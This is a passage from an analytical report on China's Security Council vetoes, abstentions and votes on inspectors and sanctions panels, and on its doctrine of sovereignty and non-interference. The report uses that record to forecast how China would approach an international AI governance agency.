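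China risked little by abstaining in these cases. Russia often made its intentions plain beforehand, so China could avoid casting an unpopular veto and the draft would still fail. Before the Crimea vote, for example, Russia's ambassador told the Council that his country's intentions were no secret. We therefore can't tell from such an abstention whether China would have blocked the same draft if Russia had let it through.

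Over Crimea, China's commitment to territorial integrity conflicted with its partnership with Russia. Liu Jieyi, then China's ambassador, told the Council that China had always respected the territorial integrity of all states. He also blamed foreign interference for the violence in Ukraine, said the draft resolution would only complicate matters, and proposed an international group to look for a political solution.

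China's explanations of vote don't show why it vetoes some drafts and abstains on others. It abstained on the American draft on Western Sahara, for example. That draft treated autonomy under Moroccan rule as the basis for a settlement, whereas China and Russia have long favoured a referendum with independence as an option, according to *Rival US and Russia resolutions on disputed Western Sahara are defeated* (Lederer, 2026). Ambassador Fu Cong objected that the draft pressed one side to accept a preset outcome, and that Washington had forced a vote while members still had major differences, Xinhua reported in *中方对美国强推西撒问题安理会决议草案表决表示遗憾* (2026). Li Baodong gave nearly the same two reasons for China's veto of the draft on Syria in February 2012.

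Even on Syria alone, it can be hard to tell why China abstains on one draft and vetoes another. In October 2016 it abstained when Russia vetoed a draft resolution on Aleppo, the first time it had not joined a Russian veto on Syria. Two months later it vetoed a milder draft calling for a seven-day truce in the same city. It vetoed renewals of cross-border aid in 2019 and 2020, then abstained when Russia vetoed renewals in 2022 and 2023.

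### Decisions China disliked and let pass

China's vote matters more when Russia does not plan to veto. On 29 November 1990, the Council passed Resolution 678, which authorised force to drive Iraq out of Kuwait. Twelve members, including the Soviet Union, voted in favour, and Cuba and Yemen voted against. China abstained, although its veto would have blocked the resolution. It had already voted for sanctions on Iraq and for naval and air blockades, but the Los Angeles Times (1990) reported that China's foreign minister, Qian Qichen, said he could not vote for this resolution because it provided for military force.

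China seems to have received something in return for abstaining. Western governments had kept their distance from Beijing since the killings around Tiananmen Square in June 1989. Days before the vote, Washington announced that it had invited Qian for talks, which a chronology from the Institute for Palestine Studies describes as apparent compensation. Sun of the Stimson Center also treats the abstention as part of an exchange, in which the West toned down its hostility.

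In March 2005 the Council referred Darfur, the region of Sudan where government forces and allied militias were killing civilians, to the International Criminal Court. The vote was 11 to 0, with Algeria, Brazil, China and the United States abstaining, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Refers Situation in Darfur, Sudan, to Prosecutor* (2005). China bought much of Sudan's oil and had never joined the court. Wang Guangya, its ambassador, said China would have preferred trials in Sudanese courts and did not favour a referral without Sudan's consent. The American delegate similarly objected that letting the court try nationals of states outside its treaty struck at "the essence of the nature of sovereignty", in the words of the United Nations record.

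The court later issued a warrant for Sudan's president, Omar al-Bashir. China had let an international body prosecute the leader of a friendly government, but it has complained about it for twenty years. In 2025 it was still urging the court to respect Sudan's judicial sovereignty, China Daily (2025) reported. Russia had voted for the Sudan referral, but when the Council voted on the same step for Syria in 2014, Russia voted no, and so did China.

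China and Russia abstained in November 2025 when the Council voted 13 to 0 for Resolution 2803, which endorsed the American plan for Gaza. The plan should have been even harder for China to accept, because it put Gaza's governance, security, aid and reconstruction under a Board of Peace headed by President Trump. Hassan (2025) argued in *By Endorsing the U.S. Gaza Plan* that the text made Palestinian self-government depend on agreements among foreign powers, in consultation with Israel. Fu complained that the plan was vague and gave Palestinians too little say. But eight Arab and Muslim-majority states had endorsed it and the State of Palestine had welcomed it, and Fu cited the region's position as a reason for not blocking the resolution.

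Two other things made that abstention easier. The board's mandate runs out at the end of 2027 unless the Council renews it, which gives China another chance to say no. Xi Jinping and Trump had also agreed a trade truce less than three weeks earlier.

On 11 March 2026, China and Russia abstained on Bahrain's resolution condemning Iran's attacks on its Gulf neighbours, which also passed 13 to 0.

### North Korea, 2006 to 2017

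China voted for sanctions on North Korea rather than abstaining. From October 2006 to December 2017, the Council unanimously adopted ten resolutions that imposed or widened those sanctions. China got parts of the main resolutions removed before it voted for them.

After North Korea tested missiles in July 2006, Japan proposed binding sanctions under Chapter VII. Wang said he had instructions to veto, and China then voted for a version without Chapter VII. After the first nuclear test that October, China accepted Chapter VII on condition that the resolution stayed within Article 41, which excludes the use of force. The text also gave states wide discretion over inspecting North Korean cargo, but Wang still told the Council that China did not approve of such inspections. In 2009 the Council called on states to search suspect ships on the high seas, but only with the consent of the country whose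 flag the ship flew. Sun thinks Russia's support for that resolution strongly influenced China.

The bargaining was clearest in September 2017, after North Korea's sixth nuclear test. The first American draft, which leaked, would have imposed a full oil embargo, frozen Kim Jong Un's assets, and allowed navies to board certain ships by force. Within a week, the Council adopted a weaker resolution, with China voting in favor. It capped refined oil supplies, held crude at existing levels, dropped the asset freeze on Kim, and again required the flag state's consent for boarding.

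In December 2017 China also voted for a resolution that said the Council "will" restrict North Korea's oil supply further if it launches another intercontinental missile. North Korea launched one in 2022, and the United States proposed the restriction, but China vetoed it. China could block the restriction it had committed to because imposing it required a new vote.

China has voted for a clause that made its own veto useless for stopping sanctions. Under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, old UN sanctions would return thirty days after a complaint unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote. France, Germany and Britain triggered this clause, known as snapback, in 2025. China and Russia proposed a delay but got only four votes, and the sanctions Lederer describes came back that September. China now says the three countries had not exhausted the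 deal's dispute procedure and that the process was legally flawed. An AI agency could use the same kind of clause to make penalties automatic. China agreed to one when the target was Iran, but after 2025 it would probably read such a clause much more carefully.

### What separates a veto from an abstention?

China explains its choice as a matter of principle. On 1 October 2026, its deputy ambassador, Sun Lei, told the General Assembly that China was always extremely cautious with the veto but would not give up its principles on major questions of right and wrong. The Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网) printed the speech in *中国在动用否决权问题上一贯极为慎重，但也绝不会放弃原则* (2026). China is indeed cautious with the veto, but its appeal to principle doesn't help predict a vote, because China decides which questions qualify.

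The votes themselves point to five conditions:

- **Taiwan.** This is the only issue on which China has vetoed alone since 1972. It can also cost a government China's protection. Sun notes that Libya invited Taiwan's president, who made a stopover there in 2006, and that China saw little reason to shield Gaddafi in 2011.
- **A government's survival.** China resists texts that might help to remove a government, by pressure or by force.
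- **The region.** China counts itself isolated when regional organisations are against it as well as the West. Sun points out that neither the Southeast Asian bloc over Myanmar nor the African Union over Zimbabwe fully backed sanctions, whereas the Arab League, the African Union and the main organisation of Islamic states had all condemned Libya's conduct.
- **Russia's company.** China has not vetoed anything since 1999 that Russia was willing to let through.
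- **Relations with Washington.** China sometimes has something to gain from letting an American text pass, as in 1990.

Russia's veto is the only one of these conditions that has been present every time China has vetoed in the past 27 years. It is not enough by itself, since China did not join more than half of Russia's vetoes. One hypothesis is that China joins Russia only when a draft would do at least one of the following: specify what government a country should have; threaten, impose, extend or monitor sanctions; send a case to an international court; open the way to the use of force; or send outsiders in without the government's consent.

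On a rough count, this rule correctly predicts what China did on 29 of the 39 Russian vetoes. It gets 14 of the 18 that China joined right, missing two ceasefire drafts on Syria and the two on Gaza. It also predicts six Chinese vetoes that never came: on aid to Syria in 2022 and 2023, sanctions on Yemen and Mali, the North Korea monitoring panel, and the MH17 tribunal. Guessing that China always abstains would get 21 right. The rule does better, but not by a huge margin, and it had the advantage of being written after the votes. The result also depends on how one classifies five drafts about investigating chemical attacks in Syria, which resemble an inspection more than any others on the list. If those count as sending outsiders in, the rule gets only 24 right.

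Hormuz is a harder test because some conditions suggested an abstention and others a veto. The Gulf monarchies wanted the text because, as Lederer and Amiri reported, they saw Iran's blockade as a threat to their existence. Trump was also due to visit China. Those two conditions predicted that China would abstain, as it had on 11 March, but it vetoed. By then Russia was voting no, and the text encouraged naval escorts during a war that might bring down the Iranian government. Both changes came together, so comparing the two votes can't show which mattered more.

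Counting Iran as part of the region would save the regional condition only by making it useless for prediction, because almost any region would then count as divided. The Arab League's support had not prevented the Syria veto of February 2012 either. In *China's Veto on Syria*, the Chinese scholar Yan Xuetong (2012) acknowledged that many people expected the Syria vetoes to offend both Arab and Western countries. He explained the vetoes by Beijing's view of the international system, of humanitarian intervention and of its own interests. Regional support seems to make a Chinese veto less likely mainly when no government's survival is at stake.

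Forecasts based on this record can be wrong. Shichor studied much the same abstentions and concluded that China was very unlikely to veto sanctions on Iran, or even the use of force. That looked right for years, as China voted for four rounds of sanctions between 2006 and 2010, but in 2026 it cast two vetoes on Iran's side.

### The vetoes nobody sees

This evidence covers only drafts that reached a vote, and sponsors choose which ones do. If sponsors always knew what China would accept and proposed nothing else, China would always get its way without casting a veto, and its record would look like that of a state with no objections. Lynch's finding that 93% of resolutions were unanimous is equally consistent with broad agreement and with sponsors having dropped whatever a permanent member disliked.

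The recorded vetoes therefore come from drafts whose sponsors misjudged how China would vote, as Bahrain did over Hormuz, or wanted the world to see the veto. Both are more likely in a public crisis than in a routine negotiation over a budget or a technical mandate, so the list of vetoes probably makes China look more preoccupied with wars and dictators than it is. The list also understates China's influence by an amount nobody can measure, especially on matters close to home. For example, the Council has never voted on a draft about Xinjiang or Tibet.

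Cases with two versions of a text are more useful, because China's limit must lie between the version that failed and the one that passed.

| Case | Version that failed or never reached a vote | Version that passed | China's vote on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea, July 2006 | Binding sanctions under Chapter VII | Demands and trade restrictions without Chapter VII | In favour |
| Syria, July 2012 | Observer mission with a threat of sanctions | Observer mission alone | In favour |
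| North Korea, September 2017 | Oil embargo, asset freeze on Kim, boarding ships by force | Oil cap, nothing on Kim, boarding by consent | In favour |
| Syria, July 2020 | Aid through two crossings without Syria's consent | Aid through one | Abstained |
| Iran, March and April 2026 | Condemnation and encouragement of naval escorts | Condemnation alone | Abstained |

In each row, the sponsors did without some means of compelling a government or bypassing it. China tolerated criticism of a friendly state, and even fairly heavy sanctions on one, once it had limited how others could enforce them. Myanmar in 2007 is an exception, because China vetoed that draft even though it contained no enforcement measures. Still, the pairs are better evidence than the vetoes alone, and they suggest that China would bargain hardest over whether an AI agency could compel governments or act without their consent.

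China's abstentions also show why a state that seldom vetoes might insist on having a veto. China got the 2017 text changed because the United States needed it not to veto. In an agency that decided by simple majority, sponsors who already had the votes would have no reason to ask what China could accept. Shichor recounts that in 1955, when Taipei still held China's seat and its veto, a leading PRC authority on international law called the veto "the political foundation of the UN charter". That position also suited Beijing because the Soviet Union was then casting vetoes on the communist side.

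China has avoided casting a veto alone since 1999. Without Russia's support on an agency's board, it might prefer consensus to a veto, because it could still block a text by objecting quietly during drafting, and would take less of the blame. But its two lone vetoes over Taiwan suggest that it would accept the blame if the matter touched China itself, as an inspection of a Chinese data centre would.

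## What does China mean by sovereignty, non-interference and a UN-centred order?

Chinese diplomats usually explain a Security Council vote by invoking sovereignty, non-interference or the UN Charter. Beijing has explained what it means by these terms in texts dating from 1954 to a white paper of June 2026. Officials wrote most of them for foreign audiences, and a government can depart from its own slogans with few consequences, so votes are better evidence where both exist. But the texts also cover whether companies should help write the rules for a new technology, which the Council has never voted on.

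### The texts

The oldest statement of China's doctrine is the Five Principles of Peaceful Coexistence, which China and India wrote into a 1954 agreement on trade with Tibet. They are mutual respect for territorial integrity and sovereignty, mutual non-aggression, mutual non-interference in internal affairs, equality and mutual benefit, and peaceful coexistence. These are promises between states, and Beijing was still outside the UN when it made them.

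Article 2(7) of the UN Charter does apply to an organisation, barring the UN from intervening in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction" of a state, except when the Council takes enforcement measures under Chapter VII. Chinese officials tend to treat this rule and the 1954 promise as the same thing. China Daily (2026) reported that Sun Lei, the deputy ambassador, listed non-interference among the Charter's fundamental tenets in January 2026. But Article 2(7) binds only the UN, so if states founded an AI agency by a separate treaty, that treaty would set the agency's limits. The domestic sphere also shrinks as states sign treaties. The Permanent Court of International Justice held in 1923 that the extent of this sphere depends on the development of international relations. A government that joined an AI agency could hardly still call large training runs on its soil a purely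 domestic matter.

The later texts are more detailed. The Chinese foreign ministry's *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on the United Nations* (2005) sets out China's views on UN reform. Ruan Zongze, vice-president of the ministry's think tank, proposed "responsible protection" in a China Daily article, *UN-authorized humanitarian intervention should seek to protect innocent civilians* (2012). The ministry's *Concept Paper on the Global Governance Initiative* (2025) explains the initiative Xi Jinping launched in September 2025, and the State Council Information Office's white paper, *More Just and Equitable Global Governance* (2026), expands on it.

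| Text | Demand on an international organisation |
|---|---|
| Five Principles, 1954 | None directly |
| UN Charter, Article 2(7) | Stay out of domestic matters, unless the Council is enforcing peace |
| Position paper, 2005 | Decide by consultation, without deadlines or forced votes; remain a body of governments |
| "Responsible protection", 2012 | Never aim to overthrow a government; monitor those who intervene |
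| Global Governance Initiative, 2025 | Write rules for new fields by "extensive consensus"; give developing countries more say; exclude nobody |
| White paper, 2026 | Keep the UN at the centre; reform existing bodies instead of replacing them |

Chinese officials often combine four separate claims. The first is that outsiders may not judge how a government rules at home. The second is that nobody may coerce a state without its consent or the Council's authority. The third is that all states have equal standing, and the fourth is that governments make the rules, not companies or civil groups. China could win any of these in a negotiation and lose the others.

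### No outside judgement of domestic rule

Under the Global Governance Initiative, every country has the right to choose its own social system and development path. China's foreign ministry had already applied this idea to specific UN reforms in 2005. It refused to classify countries as "democratic" or "non-democratic". It endorsed a new Peacebuilding Commission on the understanding that the commission would be largely advisory, with no early-warning or monitoring function. It also advised the Council against duplicating other agencies' work on infectious disease, because no accepted standard defined when an outbreak threatened international peace. Wang Guangya made much the same argument about Myanmar in 2007.

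An AI agency would face this claim whenever its work touched on politics. Testing whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon is a technical task, but an agency that assessed whether a government uses AI to censor or track its citizens would be judging how that government rules. Since 2023 Chinese regulations have required public generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values", so an international standard on political neutrality would contradict Chinese law.

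China does tolerate some outside review. It takes part in the UN's Universal Periodic Review, in which governments examine each member's human rights record in turn and make recommendations that the member can decline. It seems willing to tolerate scrutiny when every country undergoes it, other governments carry it out and there are no automatic consequences. *Responding to China's Complicated Views on International Order* (Rapp-Hooper, Chase and colleagues, 2019), a paper by American and Japanese scholars, is less charitable. It says China generally upholds rules at the global level, with the one clear exception of human rights, and accuses China of systematically undermining the human rights system.

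### No coercion without consent or the Council's authority

At their 2005 summit, UN members accepted a "responsibility to protect" (R2P) populations from genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity. The doctrine has three pillars: each state's duty to protect its own people, international help in meeting that duty, and collective action through the Security Council when a state manifestly fails to meet it. According to the United States Institute of Peace, China worked to narrow the principle and then endorsed a version that required the Council's authorisation. *Beijing's official perspectives on R2P*, from the European Centre for the Responsibility to Protect, argues that China has since steered the doctrine back towards non-interference by emphasising the first two pillars.

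China became blunter in 2011, while NATO was still bombing Libya. In a statement published by the Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect (2011), it opposed using the protection of civilians as grounds for overthrowing a government or joining a civil war. Ruan's article appeared in March 2012, a few weeks after China's second veto on Syria. Ruan did not rule out armed intervention, but set six conditions. It had to protect civilians and not a faction; only the Council could authorise it; diplomacy had to have failed; the aim could not be to overthrow a government; support for rebuilding had to follow; and the UN had to set up monitoring, evaluation and accountability. Sustainable Security's *China and the Responsibility to Protect* (2016) notes that China never formally adopted the idea as policy. Still, the last condition would put the enforcers themselves under supervision, and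 Chinese negotiators could ask for something similar in an AI agency, such as an audit of whether inspectors had taken commercial or military secrets.

China accepts coercion in principle when the Security Council authorises it. In 2005 the ministry wrote that sanctions should be a last resort with explicit time limits, but that all countries must comply strictly once the Council imposes them. In *Remarks by H.E. Wang Yi at the United Nations Security Council* (2026), the foreign minister said that military action that circumvents the Council is unacceptable and that unilateral sanctions that go beyond its resolutions lack legitimacy. UN-centred governance is therefore partly a way for China to protect itself, because it sends every question of force or sanctions to a body where China has a veto.

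The other source of legitimacy is consent, and the foreign ministry's 2005 paper supports inspections more than China's reputation would suggest. The ministry hoped that more states would accept the IAEA's Additional Protocol, which gives nuclear inspectors wider access to sites and information. It judged that the verification system for chemical weapons "generally functions well". It also favoured an immediate return to talks on verifying the ban on biological weapons, after the United States had rejected a draft protocol in 2001. But it objected to the Proliferation Security Initiative, an American-led scheme for intercepting suspicious cargoes, where this went beyond international law. Chinese doctrine is compatible with inspections under a treaty that the inspected state has signed, but not with foreign navies boarding ships on their own authority.

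### Governments make the rules

In 2005 the ministry welcomed a constructive role for civil society at the UN, provided that it did not alter the organisation's "inter-governmental nature". This condition matters more on the internet, where much of the authority developed outside governments. ICANN, a non-profit corporation in California, coordinates the world's domain names. Companies, engineers and user groups help make its decisions, while governments mostly advise.

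China's alternative is cyber sovereignty, which Xi described in a December 2015 speech as each country's right to choose its own path of cyber development, model of regulation and internet policies, and to take part in international governance as an equal. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *International Strategy of Cooperation on Cyberspace* (2017) made sovereignty one of its four basic principles. The version printed by China Daily (2017) allows internet companies and others to participate, but within a "multilateral approach" in which countries are the equal members. Another passage, reproduced by the Cyber Policy Portal, gives governments the lead, particularly on public policy and security. A government can describe almost any important question as public policy or security, so the companies would have little left to decide.

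In another text in the Cyber Policy Portal, China warns states not to abuse their superiority in facilities, technology, systems and data to interfere with other countries. Similar complaints are made about American dominance of the internet, and China could easily extend this one to AI. If an agency relied on American-designed chips that reported their location or blocked forbidden work, China could say that the US government had this kind of advantage. The Chinese foreign ministry's *China's Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance In the Digital Intelligent Age* (2026) already describes cybersecurity in an age of AI as a matter of sovereignty.

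An AI agency would make this issue harder, because the companies that build the most advanced models know more about them than any government does. China could accept those companies as advisers, but it would probably oppose giving them votes or letting independent scientists overrule member states. Taiwan would also complicate decisions about who can take part. In the United Nations' *Letter dated 29 September 2025 from the Permanent Representative of China* (2025), Beijing called Taiwan an inalienable part of its territory and complained about states that had spoken of the island's "participation" in the UN. Under China's view of who counts as a government, a governments-only rule would exclude Taipei's officials, but Taiwanese firms could still gain entry if the chip industry had votes.

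### Equal states and a permanent veto

The white paper calls sovereign equality the supreme norm of relations between states. Yet China, as a permanent member of the Security Council, has a veto that 188 other UN members lack. In the concept paper, the foreign ministry introduces China in a single sentence as both a permanent member and "the biggest developing country".

Some of those members object to the veto. Malaysia's delegate told the General Assembly that it is undemocratic and contrary to sovereign equality, and Kenya's delegate also questioned it, according to the United Nations. Malaysia wants a veto to count only if at least two permanent members cast it with the support of three elected members, and a majority of the Assembly then endorses it.

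China defends the veto as part of the Charter. In *Remarks by China's Permanent Representative to the UN Ambassador Fu Cong*, Fu (2025) called it a "safety valve" and a necessary arrangement to make major countries coordinate and keep them from confronting each other. Other officials speak of duty. Wang Yi said that Council membership brings "not privileges, but responsibilities". Fromer reported in the South China Morning Post (SCMP) that, after the 2022 veto on North Korea, ambassador Zhang Jun told the Assembly it would be "derelict of duty" for the Council to adopt a resolution without principle. China also accepted the rule that the Assembly debates every veto, but according to SCMP, China and Russia were the only permanent members that did not co-sponsor it.

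The safety-valve argument is serious because forcing a measure through against a nuclear power could start the kind of war the Council exists to prevent. But it rests on power, since it gives a veto to the states that are most dangerous to overrule, and it doesn't reconcile the veto with equality. The argument from duty is weaker because it could excuse any veto, including the American ones on Gaza that Fu condemned as abuse in the same speech. The white paper also lists blocking Council resolutions among the offences of "a certain major power", though China published it ten weeks after its own veto over Hormuz.

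In an AI agency with its own treaty, China could not simply cite the Charter to justify special rights. It would have to argue for them in front of the developing countries it claims to speak for. A consensus rule would be less embarrassing, because China could block decisions while every member remained formally equal. China already leans towards consensus in its statements. In 2005 it opposed forcing a vote on Council reform without consensus, and in 2025 Fu complained that sponsors were pushing drafts to a vote despite substantial disagreement. The Global Governance Initiative's phrase "extensive consensus" is looser, though, and a large majority might satisfy it. China could use the phrase to defend a single state's objection or to dismiss one.

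### Who else gets a permanent seat?

China wants more developing countries on the Council, but not more permanent members. In further *Remarks by China's Permanent Representative to the UN Ambassador Fu Cong* (2025), to the General Assembly, Fu supported regional and rotating seats and criticised the idea of "one election giving permanent terms". Fu also rejected deadlines and piecemeal changes, which slows any reform. Fu called Japan "totally unqualified" for a permanent seat after its prime minister's remarks on defending Taiwan.

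On Africa, Fu promised to address a "historical injustice" through "priority and special arrangements". António Guterres used nearly the same phrase in the United Nations' *UN Secretary-General calls on Security Council*, but he was referring to the lack of *permanent* African representation. The African Union has asked since 2005 for two permanent seats with vetoes. China's wording could mean those seats or a few more elected ones. Security Council Report (2026) records that negotiators in the Assembly have discussed both extending the veto to new countries and abolishing it, but China's position leads to neither. In an AI agency, the same preferences would favour a broad board with many developing countries and count against the IAEA's practice of designating the most technologically advanced states. That practice would protect China's seat but might also give Japan a lasting one.

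Some Chinese scholars go further than their government. In *Preparing the UN Security Council for Today's Challenges*, Henry Huiyao Wang (2025), who heads the Beijing think tank Center for China and Globalization, proposed a way to override a lone veto. The plan is Wang's own, not Chinese policy. The Council would have 21 members, drawn from the G20, including the African Union and the European Union. The five permanent members would keep their seats, and the other 16 would become permanent associates without vetoes. If one permanent member vetoed a resolution, it could still pass with the support of 15 Council members and two-thirds of the General Assembly. Two permanent members together could still block it permanently.

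Wang's plan departs from official policy in at least three ways: it weakens the veto, abolishes the rotating seats and gives Japan a permanent seat. Yet China would lose little under it. China's 18 joint vetoes with Russia could not have been overridden; only the three it cast alone could have been. Russia, which vetoes alone far more often, would have had much more to lose and would have needed China's vote more often. Malaysia's rule would have been far harsher on both, because only the Zimbabwe veto of 2008 had the support of three elected members. Members might have voted differently under other rules, but the comparison shows that the effect of a "limit" on the veto depends heavily on its details. A two-member veto would suit China much less in an AI agency where Russia had no seat than it would in the Council.

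Neither plan is likely to be tested soon, because any permanent member can refuse to ratify an amendment to the Charter.

### Does China follow its own doctrine?

Critics can point to several cases in which China has not followed its own doctrine. It tells others not to interfere, yet it blocked UN observers for Guatemala because of that country's ties with Taiwan. After Lithuania let Taiwan open a representative office in Vilnius in 2021, Lithuanian exporters found that Chinese customs would not clear their goods. China condemns unilateral sanctions and "long-arm jurisdiction", but in 2021 it sanctioned European legislators and researchers. In October 2025 it announced licensing rules for some foreign-made goods that contained tiny amounts of Chinese rare earths, though it suspended them a month later. The most serious departure from its doctrine of sovereignty is that it did not condemn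 Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

Rapp-Hooper and colleagues also cite the South China Sea, where China has built islands and pressed its claims while using an exception in the law of the sea treaty to avoid arbitration. They also accuse China of exploiting the consensus rule of ASEAN, the Southeast Asian bloc. China is not a member of ASEAN, so it can only have done this through member states. A friendly government could similarly object on China's behalf in an AI agency run by consensus.

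The best Chinese reply takes the cases separately. On Taiwan, Beijing regards official dealings with Taipei as interference in China's own affairs, so it sees the pressure as defensive. It sanctioned Europeans in response to European sanctions over Xinjiang, and international law lets an injured state take proportionate countermeasures. On Ukraine, China's four principles begin with the sovereignty and territorial integrity of all countries, and Beijing has not recognised Russia's annexations. Many Chinese scholars add that only hegemons get away with hypocrisy, citing the United States, which invaded Iraq in 2003 and never ratified the law of the sea treaty.

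Some of this holds up, though American hypocrisy, however real, doesn't make China's conduct consistent with its principles. The European case does look like retaliation, whether or not the original sanctions were unlawful. But Lithuania had imposed no sanctions on China, and Guatemala was exercising its own sovereignty when it chose its diplomatic partners. On Ukraine, China's principles also call for taking the "legitimate security concerns of all parties" seriously, which gives Moscow an excuse that the commitment to territorial integrity would deny it.

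The inconsistency matters for a forecast mainly because it runs in one direction. The doctrine indicates fairly well what China does not want others to do to it, but it is not a reliable guide to how China treats smaller states. Under any voting rules, a government on an agency's board might fear for its exports if it voted to find a Chinese company in violation.

### What the doctrine rules out, and what it leaves open

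Under its stated doctrine, China could not accept an AI agency that judged how governments use AI on their own citizens, gave companies votes, admitted Taiwan's government as a member, or let a group of countries impose penalties without the Security Council's approval. It would also object to being excluded. The concept paper rejects all "discriminatory and exclusionary arrangements", which would probably cover a coalition that wrote the rules first and invited Beijing to sign later.

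It is less clear whether China would require the agency to be part of the UN. Wang Yi told the Council in May 2026 that states should not establish alternatives to the UN, but in the same speech he listed new organisations that China had initiated and an AI organisation that it was preparing. China presents such bodies as supplements to the UN. A separate agency therefore seems acceptable to China if it helps to found the agency and the treaty's wording is sufficiently respectful of the UN.

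It is also unclear how much China would pay towards an AI agency. The Global Governance Initiative asks developed countries to provide more resources, and China still classes itself as developing, although it pays over 20% of the UN's regular budget. Chatham House's *China sets out its vision for a new global order* (2026) describes the white paper as balancing global ambitions against financial restraint. China might well offer a larger contribution in return for more influence over the staff, or cite its developing status and pay less.

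The doctrine does not fix a voting rule either. Sovereign equality could mean one vote per state, which would leave China with a tiny share of the votes, or consensus, which would let it block decisions. China also accepts weighted voting in some institutions, since the white paper calls for realigning IMF quotas, not abolishing them.

China accepts that inspectors may enter a country that has consented, but none of its texts settles whether a state consents once, when it signs the treaty, or again before each visit. This is the largest gap in its doctrine. If signing is enough, China could join an agency with strong inspection powers and still claim that nobody had infringed its sovereignty. If each visit needs fresh consent, China could block inspections on its own soil without demanding a formal veto.

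## How has China voted on inspectors and monitoring panels?

China's doctrine does not specify what counts as consent to an inspection, but its votes are more specific. Since 1991 the Security Council has set up several bodies to check what governments were hiding, and China has had to take a position on each.

An AI agency's inspectors could do three jobs, and China's record differs on each. China seldom objects to routine checks, which for AI would be visits, usually scheduled, to data centres that governments have declared. It bargains hard over inspections on demand, which are prompted by a suspected violation, such as an undeclared training run. It used to vote for some findings of blame, or attribution, but now usually opposes these official statements that a particular government or company broke the rules.

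### Monitors created by the Security Council

| Date | Decision | For–against–abstaining | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 Apr 1991 | Create weapons inspectors for Iraq | 12–1–2 | In favour |
| 17 Dec 1999 | Replace them with a new commission (Resolution 1284) | 11–0–4 | Abstained |
| 8 Nov 2002 | Give the new inspectors much wider access (Resolution 1441) | 15–0–0 | In favour |
| 29 Mar 2005 | Create a panel of experts on Sudan | 12–0–3 | Abstained |
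| 12 Jun 2009 | Create a panel on North Korea | 15–0–0 | In favour |
| 9 Jun 2010 | Create a panel on Iran | 12–2–1 | In favour |
| 14 Oct 2010 | Renew the Sudan panel | 14–0–1 | Abstained |
| 7 Aug 2015 | Create an investigation to identify users of chemical weapons in Syria | 15–0–0 | In favour |
| 17 Nov 2016 | Renew it for a year | 15–0–0 | In favour |
| 24 Oct 2017 | Renew it again | 11–2–2, vetoed by Russia | Abstained |
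| 16 Nov 2017 | Renew it (US draft) | 11–2–2, vetoed by Russia | Abstained |
| 16 Nov 2017 | Renew it on Russia's terms | 4–7–4, failed | In favour |
| 17 Nov 2017 | Renew it for 30 days (Japanese draft) | 12–2–1, vetoed by Russia | Abstained |
| 28 Mar 2024 | Renew the North Korea panel | 13–1–1, vetoed by Russia | Abstained |
| 17 Sep 2026 | Renew the Iran panel | 11–2–2, vetoed by China and Russia | Against |

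China voted against a monitor only once in these 15 votes, and that was the most recent. It never opposed the creation of one.

The first inspectors, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), worked in Iraq until December 1998. That month their chairman, Richard Butler, reported that Iraq was not cooperating, and the United States and Britain began bombing the next day. Newspapers soon reported that American intelligence had used the inspections to spy. A year later the Council voted on a replacement for UNSCOM. The United Nations' *Security Council Establishes New Monitoring Commission for Iraq Adopting Resolution 1284 (1999)* (1999) records the complaints of China's ambassador, Qin Huasun. He said that UNSCOM had misled the Council, brought chemical agents into Baghdad without asking it, and decided on its own to withdraw. He also said that UNSCOM had reported a lack of full cooperation even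 though hundreds of inspections had gone well and only a few had hit minor problems. He demanded that the Council exercise "absolute control and supervision" over the new commission.

The resolution gave the Council much of that control. The Council would approve the commission's head, organisational plan and programme of work, and the staff would be international civil servants. In January 2000 the Secretary-General proposed Rolf Ekéus, who had led UNSCOM in its early years, as head. China, Russia and France objected, and the Council settled on Hans Blix.

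China had nevertheless abstained on the resolution, partly because it treated good and bad inspection reports differently. A bad report would end any suspension of sanctions within five working days unless the Council decided otherwise, but a good report would only lead to another Council decision. Qin wanted a good report to suspend the sanctions automatically, so China did not object to automatic consequences when they helped the inspected state.

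In 2002 China voted for Resolution 1441, one of the most intrusive inspection mandates ever written. It allowed inspectors to enter any site in Iraq without notice, including presidential palaces, and to take scientists abroad for interviews. China, France and Russia declared jointly that the resolution did not automatically authorize force and that any violation would come back to the Council. China was willing to impose inspections on demand on another country as long as the Council decided what to do with the results. That condition had little effect, because the United States and Britain invaded four months after the vote without a further resolution.

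Panels of experts, such as those created for North Korea and Sudan, have no right to enter any country's territory. Their members examine seized cargo, shipping records and satellite images, question governments, and report to a sanctions committee of all fifteen Council members. These committees decide by consensus, so China can hold up a report or an appointment without casting a public vote.

China delayed publication of a North Korea panel report for about six months in 2010. The following year it blocked another, which described suspected missile trade between North Korea and Iran through a neighbouring country that diplomats identified as China. The Sudan panel reported in October 2010 that it had found Chinese-made ammunition at the scenes of attacks in Darfur. China tried to have the report changed, then abstained on renewing the panel. In these cases the evidence pointed at least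 partly towards China, and China opposed the reports but let the panels survive. It would probably care a great deal about who can see, edit and publish an AI inspector's report.

China abstained in March 2024 when Russia vetoed the renewal of the North Korea panel. The United States said the panel had been renewed unanimously for 14 years until it began reporting on Russia's own violations, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Extend Mandate for Expert Panel Assisting Sanctions Committee*. China talked mainly about the sanctions, which it said should not be "set in stone or be indefinite". The Arms Control Association's *Russia Ends North Korean Sanctions Panel* reported that China had also backed a Russian proposal to make the sanctions themselves subject to yearly renewal. This was a much larger demand than closing the panel, because either country could then have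 ended the sanctions with a single veto.

Eleven governments, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, have since set up their own team outside the UN to monitor the sanctions. China had a national on the old panel and a say over its reports, but it has neither in the new team. This gives China a reason not to push an official monitor so hard that it collapses.

**Syria.** In 2015 China voted to create a joint investigation by the UN and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), with an explicit mandate to name those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. In 2016 the investigators blamed Syrian government forces for chlorine attacks and Islamic State for a mustard gas attack, and China still voted to renew the investigation that November. Three months later China joined Russia in vetoing sanctions based on the findings. At that stage, China would accept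 a finding against a friendly government as long as it could block the punishment.

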